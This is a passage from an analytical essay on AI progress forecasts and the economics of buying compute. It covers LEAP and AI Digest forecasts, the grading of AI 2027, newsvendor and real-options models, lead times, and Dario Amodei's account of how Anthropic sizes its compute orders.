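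The evidence for LEAP's next miss is firmer. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

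Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR's trend since 2023, a doubling about every 129 days, would have given nearly 6 hours, though the comparison is approximate because that trend is for 50% success. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow, and their longer forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 would mean only one and a quarter doublings in three to four years.

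### A year that forecasters mostly got right

Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some respondents started from higher scores than others.

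| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; the human baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

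Most of the respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. This optimism does not seem to explain their success, because those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

Respondents predicted test scores reasonably well but did much worse on revenue, even only a year ahead. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the higher figure. For an investor, the revenue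 error is more worrying than the errors on test scores.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario included enough numerical predictions for the group to grade it. A grade of 100% means events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means they moved half as fast.

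The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave the scenario a grade of about 65% for 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

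The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which mostly grew as predicted. The group preferred the lower figure because most of its uncertainty about dates comes from "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you", so it gave little credit for predicting compute correctly. By August 2026, the pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

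A grade below 100% also doesn't mean the group's own forecasts were equally wrong. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Kokotajlo says the group expected the milestones later than 2027 even when it published the scenario.

Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, also pushed back their forecast for the first "weakly general AI". In late July 2026, the forecast date was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a form of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school mathematics and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Developers have little commercial reason to build one system that does all four, so the later date may reflect what they choose to build more than what their compute could achieve.

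### Dates for different milestones

Long-range forecasts can't yet be scored, and forecasters' short-range records are little help in choosing between them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project uses several milestones:

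- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
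|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 if it arrives before 2100; middle half from 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 on the same condition |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027; 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029; 80% range from January 2027 to January 2050 |
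| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030; 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070 |

The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AGI would become more likely than not in the late 2050s.

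Wording caused a different problem in an earlier LEAP question about slower and faster scenarios. The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure.

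Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. That milestone requires at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI, although it has no limit on cost. The LEAP panel had answered half a year earlier, before important new evidence, but the two groups plainly also disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

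The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030: it could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A data centre ordered in 2026 would open well before 2030.

### How quickly the dates move

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than he had expected and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August it was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the start of the year.

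A simple model from the August update shows why small changes in the inputs move the date so far. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, U\* the factor at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d the number of months in which U − 1 doubles. Then

months remaining = d × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U − 1))

With Kokotajlo's estimates (U = 2, U\* = 20 and d = 5), the answer is 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggest d is about 3.6, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If the speed-up today is fourfold, as the same staff reported in April, the answer with d = 5 is 13 months. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and no one has measured U precisely.

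METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

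A result with less than a 4% chance under a model is strong evidence against that model if the measurement is right. At the bottom of METR's range, though, an 80% share would mean a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would probably have been much less surprising. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people are reacting to things they could have learned months earlier.

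### Why panels don't forecast the return on compute

Nearly all of these forecasts predict what AI will achieve by a given date, so they don't isolate the effect of more compute. In the survey that included LiveCodeBench Pro, LEAP's experts also forecast that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The two forecasts together don't show what LiveCodeBench Pro score the experts would expect with half as much capacity.

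Some older forecasts did separate compute from methods. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built models that used spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to predict when advanced AI would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they came close on spending and on compute per dollar, and more or less predicted the data-centre boom. But they expected efficiency to grow by 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so a planner who correctly predicted how much compute the industry would buy could still have underestimated its value by a factor of about 65.

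Panels could help by answering conditional questions, and a few have tried. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. The study covered what might follow if AI systems began to automate AI research, but not how much a larger training budget would improve AI systems.

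Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that conditional questions are unpopular with prediction markets because the markets have to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met. AI forecasting systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and can answer any number of conditional ones cheaply. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

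Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure the effect of compute. Suppose a panel predicts that OpenAI's models will be much better if it doubles its training budget than if it doesn't. OpenAI is more likely to double the budget when its small experiments have gone well, so part of the predicted difference would come from good methods. It would be more useful for the panel to predict the scores at two budgets with the same training method. To check those forecasts, someone would have to train both models, or at least know how much compute went into comparable ones, and the leading developers don't publish that.

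## Economic models of when to buy compute

A developer with the best available forecast still has to decide how much compute to order and when. Economists have standard models for both decisions. In these models, the best choice depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how much the developer loses if it is too high or too low.

### How much to order before demand is known

The newsvendor model is named after a vendor who must buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worth little by evening, but if the vendor runs out, customers buy elsewhere. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the model to introduce planning for large computing jobs, where a planner might have to decide how many servers to reserve.

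Suppose that a unit of capacity costs c, and that over its life it earns p if customers use it and nothing if they don't. The developer orders q units before it knows demand, D. The last unit earns money only if demand exceeds q, so its expected profit is

p × P(D > q) − c

The developer should keep adding units until this reaches zero. At that point, the chance that demand falls short of the order is

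P(D ≤ q) = (p − c)/p

If a unit of compute costs 1 and earns 3 when used, the developer should buy enough to cover demand up to its 67th percentile, because (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

For example, suppose the developer expects demand to grow by a median factor of 5 before the capacity opens, with a 68% range of 2.5 to 10. That range extends a factor of two in either direction, roughly the combined error in the earlier four-link example. If demand is lognormally distributed, the 67th percentile is 5 × 2^0.43, or about 6.7. The developer should therefore order capacity for 6.7 times today's demand, a third more than its median forecast.

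The target depends heavily on the profit margin. It falls to 3.7 times today's demand if a used unit earns 1.5, and rises to about 12 times if the unit earns 10. A developer that runs short may also lose more than the immediate sale, which is a reason to order more than the simple rule gives. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that too little capacity can make AI services worse and less reliable, which could drive customers to a rival.

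The rule treats the price as fixed, but new capacity tends to lower it. *AI for AI* (2026) models this effect for the power supply of data centres. Each new power plant reduces the price that all plants receive, so investors can rationally stop building while demand is still growing. A developer faces the same problem if it and its rivals all open data centres in the same year.

The scenario analysis *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) illustrates how a small change in the demand forecast can turn a shortage into a glut. Under announced plans, the industry's capacity grows about 2.6-fold by 2029, while the data that chips must move to process each token falls by about 30% a year. If token volume grows 1.5-fold a year, the need for capacity rises only 5% a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), and the industry uses about 45% of its capacity by 2029.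 If token volume grows twofold a year, supply and demand roughly balance, and at 2.5-fold growth capacity is short throughout.

### Surviving a bad outcome

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit, which makes sense for someone who places a similar order every morning. A developer places far fewer orders, and a single order that is too large can bankrupt it, as Amodei has argued about Anthropic's own purchases.

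Suppose the developer has no reserves and wants to survive even if demand is at its 5th percentile, about 1.6 times today's. It would then earn 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so it can order at most 4.8 units at a cost of 1 each, which is less than it would need for its median forecast. But ordering 4.8 units instead of 6.7 lowers average profit by only about 7%, because the last units in the larger order earn barely more than they cost on average.

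Cash, resale and cancellable contracts all raise the limit. The table shows by how much in the same example.

| Arrangement | Largest order the developer can survive |
|---|---|
| None of these | 4.8 |
| Cash equal to the cost of 1.9 units | 6.7 |
| Resale of unused units at 10% of cost | 5.2 |
| Resale of unused units at 30% of cost | 6.2 |
| Right to cancel half the order for 20% of its price | 8.0 |

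Resale is of limited use to a developer, because it most needs to sell when demand is weak and its rivals are selling too. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that such fire sales cause losses that grow with debt, since AI hardware has few other uses. Resale prices also fall as hardware ages. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) claim in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that AI chips are useful for one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six.

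A short lease works more like a cancellable contract. A slide deck from Columbia Business School lists hedging against uncertain compute needs as one reason large cloud companies increasingly lease data centres. The landlord then bears the risk that the tenant won't need the building later. It will presumably charge for this, which raises c, so the developer has to weigh a higher cost in every outcome against a lower chance of bankruptcy.

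The next table keeps the median forecast at 5 and changes only its uncertainty.

| 68% range for demand | Order with the highest average profit | Largest order the developer can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 7.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 1.25 to 20 | 9.1 | 1.5 |

Greater uncertainty raises the most profitable order, because a used unit earns more than an unused one loses. But the largest order the developer can survive falls much faster. When forecasts are more uncertain, a developer with a large cash reserve can therefore buy more, while one that depends on next year's revenue has to buy less. Better forecasts are worth most to the second kind of developer. In the example, halving the forecast error (on a logarithmic scale) would let it raise its order from 4.8 to 5.8 units.

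### What waiting is worth

The newsvendor has to order now or not at all, but a developer can often wait and learn more. The standard theory of such decisions, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, treats an investment that a company can postpone but not undo as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the investment should earn enough to cover the option's value as well as its own cost.

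Suppose that a data centre costs 100 and has an even chance of being worth 250, if models improve enough, or 40 if they don't. Buying today yields an average profit of 45. If waiting a year would settle the question, the developer could buy only in the good case and make 150 half the time. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that investors require a 15% annual return on AI capital. At that rate, the average profit from waiting is worth about 65 today, so the developer does better by waiting, even though buying now would be profitable on average.

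It doesn't take much to reverse this result:

- **Rivals.** If a competitor opens first and takes some of the customers, the data centre is worth less in the good case. Waiting stops being worthwhile once this value falls from 250 to about 204, a loss of less than a fifth.
- **Scarce supply.** Next year the developer may not be able to get chips and power at today's price. It should buy now if it thinks its chance of getting them is below about 69%.
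- **Long lead times.** A data centre that takes two years to build will open into a market that next year's evidence only partly predicts. If that evidence has less than about a 78% chance of pointing to the right case, the developer should buy now.

The last figure is a demanding standard for a forecast. A signal that was right three times out of four would not justify a year's delay here, though it would be useful in many other settings.

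### Whether uncertainty raises or lowers investment

Published models of AI investment disagree about the effect of uncertainty. *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which a planner chooses how much to invest in compute, and the effective compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can automate. In the basic version, the planner knows this relationship exactly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the optimal choice is then to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, and calls this result dubious. In another version, the planner faces several possible relationships, and this uncertainty can make it more cautious and lower total investment.

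Wachter and Wachter find the opposite effect. In their model, companies choose their capital a year before they know how productive it will be. If AI productivity has some chance p of jumping by a factor J in the following year, the best amount of capital rises by a factor of

(1 − p + p × J^(2/3))^(3/2)

The exponents come from the assumption that capital receives a third of income. With p = 0.5 and J = 2.7, the best capital stock is about 78% larger than it would be with no chance of a jump, even before any jump occurs.

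The difference comes largely from how much a company loses if it buys capital it turns out not to need. In the simplest version of Wachter and Wachter's model, companies can shed unwanted capital at full value, so they lose little by preparing for a jump that never comes. In the real-options example, a developer that buys too early is left with an asset that cost 100 and is worth 40. Real AI capacity falls between these cases. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a surplus of them shrinks even if the company sells none, but buildings and power contracts last much longer.

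The factor of 2.7 also comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter add up actual, forecast and estimated capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from 2024 to 2027. The total is about $2.45 trillion, nearly four times the roughly $620 billion of AI capital they estimate the companies had before. They then calculate how much productivity must have risen for this spending to break even. The result is the belief that would justify the investment, not evidence that the belief is correct, and they acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic. For individual companies, the implied increase ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

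These models all depend on a scaling curve. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) derives how the most profitable model size and training budget change as chips and methods improve. It cites five published pairs of exponents for the loss formula, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues and Besiroglu and colleagues. If compute is split optimally between model size and data, halving the excess loss takes between about 50 and 960 times the compute, depending on the pair. With the wrong pair, a developer could apply the economic model correctly and still choose a budget that is far too large or too small.

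### When a small test is enough

A developer can buy compute in stages instead of waiting or buying everything at once. Epoch AI expects investors to finance large increases in roughly tenfold steps, checking the returns before each one. Suppose a thousandfold expansion costs 1,000 units, and the developer instead spends 10, then 100, then 1,000. If none of the earlier equipment can be reused, buying in stages adds 11% to the total cost. But if the first stage fails, the developer loses 10 units instead of 1,000.

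Scaling up in steps works only if each step provides information about the next one. Each step usually does so for pretraining loss, and the pilot runs can be much smaller than a tenth of the target run, as OpenAI's were for GPT-4. Small runs can also show that a new training method becomes unstable or inefficient as compute grows, which Epoch AI gives as another reason to scale up in steps.

To predict task scores, developers have to run a test closer to full size, perhaps a seventh of the final run if Krajewski and colleagues' results are a guide. Even a test that large may not reveal an ability that appears only above some level of compute, in which case they have to train the large model to find out. New RL methods are an intermediate case. Developers can try them on small models first, but Epoch AI notes that testing them on larger ones takes more time and compute because the model has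 to work through many practice tasks.

A developer can sometimes train a larger model without a new data centre by giving the training run more of its existing chips for longer. If its final run normally gets 10% of its chips for three months, giving it 50% for six months would provide ten times the compute, but leave only half the chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI thinks leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way. Reallocating chips would also let a developer test the next point on the scaling curve before deciding whether to expand its whole fleet.

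Demand for a new ability is harder to test, because customers can't reliably say what they would pay for something they have never used. A developer may have to release the model to find out. It can also learn from a rival's release of a similar model, which costs nothing but means reaching the market second.

### Why rivals buy early

If arriving first is worth more than arriving second, each company has a reason to order compute slightly before its competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises a line of research that combines such races with real options. In these models, companies invest earlier and earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. By then, they have lost much of the value of waiting, although each would have preferred that they all wait.

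Rivalry affects the size of orders as well as their timing. In a simple textbook model of a contest, companies divide a market worth 100 in proportion to what they spend. With two companies, each spends 25 and gets half the market. If both spent 10, each would still get half and save 15, but either could then gain by spending more. With five companies, each spends 16, so together they spend 80% of what the market is worth.

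*The AI investment race* applies a contest model to the AI industry, using company accounts and disclosed deals. In its cautious baseline, companies invest about 50% more than would be efficient for society, rising to about three times the efficient amount if lower prices attract few additional customers. Committing early also makes a bust more likely, because companies take on debt before they know how productive the technology will be. These results depend on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If customers spread their spending among many developers, companies gain less from racing.

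Some companies might race to build artificial general intelligence even if they expected to regret winning. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), this happens once the market exceeds a critical size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion. A company that holds back still suffers if its rival builds a dangerous system, so making the possible catastrophe worse does not lead either company to slow down.

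A large compute order from a competitor is therefore weak evidence that its scaling curve looks good. The competitor might have better forecasts, or it might only be trying to avoid being second.

### Waiting for cheaper chips and better methods

A developer can gain from waiting even if it learns nothing about demand, because chips and training methods keep improving. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this to work out how long a training run should last.

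Suppose that a developer wants a finished model by time T and has a fixed budget. The amount of calculation per second that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the developer buys its chips and starts the run at time S, the total compute is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later gives it better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

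T − S = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the growth rate g was 0.281 a year from hardware improvements alone, which makes the best length for a training run about 3.6 years. Improving methods are another reason to start later, because a developer usually fixes its method at the beginning of a run. Adding 0.541 a year for better methods shortens the best length to about 1.2 years.

Epoch AI later updated the calculation and found that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, if hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. A run half as long still achieves about 82% as much, after allowing for the better methods, and a run twice as long achieves about 74%. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the highest of the estimates mentioned earlier, the best length would fall to less than three months.

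Since 2020, the length of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

This argument treats progress as smooth, but Sevilla and colleagues expect real-world uncertainty to favour shorter runs, because a long run ties up money. It also assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer that rents a small share of a cloud company's capacity could instead wait until just before its deadline and use many more chips at once.

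More importantly, the best time to start a training run isn't necessarily the best time to buy chips. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI now or later, has a useful way to express the difference. If technology improves from m₀ to M after a company invests, the company ends up with

m₀ + ρ(M − m₀)

where ρ is the share of later progress that its existing system can use. Chips bought today can run most of next year's training methods, so for methods ρ is close to 1. They can't turn into next year's chips, so for hardware ρ is close to 0. Better methods are therefore a reason to delay a training run but not a reason to delay buying the chips, unless they greatly reduce how much compute the developer needs.

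Whether a developer should wait for better hardware depends on whether a chip bought now would earn more in the meantime than it costs to own. The yearly cost of owning a chip is the return the money could have earned elsewhere plus the chip's loss of value. Wachter and Wachter put the first at 15% of the chip's price and the second at 25% for a chip that lasts four years. A developer should therefore buy now if it expects the chip to earn more than 40% of its price in the coming year. In the newsvendor example, a unit that costs 1 and earns 3 over four years of constant use earns 75% of its price each year. The developer should wait only if it expects to use the unit less than about 53% of the time.

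If chips have useful lives of only one to three years, as Kshirsagar and Chen argue, the annual cost is much higher, between about 48% and 115% of the price. A chip that sits idle for its first year might then never pay for itself.

### How much compute there will be to buy

A forecast that assumes 10^29 FLOP is useful only if the developer can get that much compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four possible limits on scaling to estimate how large a training run would be physically possible by 2030. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

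| Limit | Largest training run it would allow by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Power is likely to run short first. Training Llama 3's largest model took 27 megawatts, and a run of that size would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three. The run would then need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

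The high end of the range for chip manufacturing is 50 times the low end. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, that difference changes the excess loss by a factor of about 1.8, so even someone who knew the curve perfectly would be quite uncertain about how well the best model of 2030 would perform.

The estimate also covers only what developers could build. Epoch AI put the cost of the necessary cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would spend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that weak revenue could lead companies to cut investment sharply, which would slow the growth of training compute. How far developers move along the scaling curve therefore depends partly on their earlier results, because disappointing models bring in less money for the next one.

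More recent figures suggest that the supply of computing power is growing somewhat more slowly than the fourfold yearly growth in training compute assumed in that estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, but only until runs reached their best length. After that, a developer could keep to the fourfold trend only by giving its largest run a growing share of its chips.

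### Longer lead times

Larger compute orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates how long a developer must wait at different levels of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
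| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time, although the same article later implies eight months. In 2025, it estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute and that this total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

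Lead times slow the developer down and also make its forecasting problem harder. The next table uses the newsvendor example again, in which demand grows by a median factor of 5 over two years, and assumes that forecast errors are independent from year to year.

| Lead time | Median growth in demand | Order with the highest average profit | Largest order the developer can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
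| 1 year | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 years | 5 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 11 | 16 | 8.3 |

With a one-year lead time, the developer can safely place the most profitable order, but with three years it can afford only about half that amount. The share falls to about a third if it has misjudged the growth rate, which makes the error go in the same direction every year. A company without large reserves therefore has to become more cautious as its projects get bigger, even if its yearly forecasts are no worse.

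Companies that have been too cautious also can't catch up quickly. In the frictionless version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the industry should invest $741 billion in 2029 if productivity doesn't jump again that year and $5.8 trillion if it does. No supplier could respond to such a difference within a year, so their more realistic version lets companies close only a third of the gap each year. They leave modeling the lead times for chips and power directly to later research.

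Outsiders can't easily tell how much data-centre capacity is being built, even for the current year. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres with satellite images, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. If Sightline is right, a developer that waits may find little capacity to rent. If SemiAnalysis is right, supply would be much less tight.

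Epoch AI considers several reasons lead times could matter less than it expects. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value without waiting for sales. Construction can also be much faster, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the one to two years typical for a project of that size. A developer that could always build that quickly would rarely need to forecast demand more than a few months ahead, but Epoch AI has little evidence on how much extra it costs to do so.

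## What AI companies committed to, 2024 to 2026

A company that signs a contract for computing capacity loses money if it is wrong, so its orders should be better evidence of its beliefs than its executives' forecasts. But the size of an order depends on customers, lenders and rivals as well as on how good the company expects its models to be. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei described how Anthropic weighs these factors. Anthropic went public nine months later, and outsiders can now compare what he said with what the company signed.

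### Why Amodei bought less than he might need

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. A developer has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so early in 2026 he was deciding how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027. If growth continued, annual revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

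The $800 billion case is the weakest of the three because it assumes that the company spends all its expected revenue on compute and has no reserves. Later in the interview, Amodei used a simplified example in which $100 billion of compute brings in $150 billion of revenue. With that margin, revenue could fall a third short of the forecast before the company lost money. The other two cases don't depend on the margin. Fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the forecast, and a year's delay would leave revenue at a tenth of the forecast.

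Amodei was less sure of revenue than of the technology. He had a hunch that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" were one or two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or possibly as many as five. His hardest case was medicine, where an AI system might find a cure quickly but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reaches large companies months later than individual developers, because the companies' legal and security teams have to approve it first.

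He therefore bought enough compute for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another tenfold increase every year. He also suspected that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet". That remark is weaker evidence because he was talking about competitors, but if he is right, some of the industry's largest orders aren't based on a careful forecast.

### Profit as a forecasting error

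According to Amodei, a developer's profit or loss in a given year depends mostly on how well it predicted demand. The developer buys compute first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. In his example, the developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, and each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3. The table extends the example to weaker and stronger demand.

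| Revenue | Compute used for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

A developer that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates it makes a large profit but has little compute left to train the next model. Investors therefore can't conclude from a profit that the developer planned well, because it may just have ordered too little compute.

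Amodei thinks the spare compute in the first row is little compensation, because the returns to research compute are logarithmic. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the budget would cost $20 billion and give researchers 1.4 times as much compute. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, that lowers the excess loss by about 5%. Amodei said a developer might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. Sam Altman assumed a similar logarithmic rule in *Three Observations*, so the two executives disagree more about the value of additional compute than about the shape of the curve.

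### Patel's objection

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. He said it would make sense for someone with "more moderate timelines", but that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. He argued that if established companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the developer could have them do AI research.

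Amodei asked in reply whether a developer would gain much more from buying $1 trillion of compute a year than from buying $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, the larger budget would lower the excess loss by about 17% if the developer spent the same share of either budget on training.

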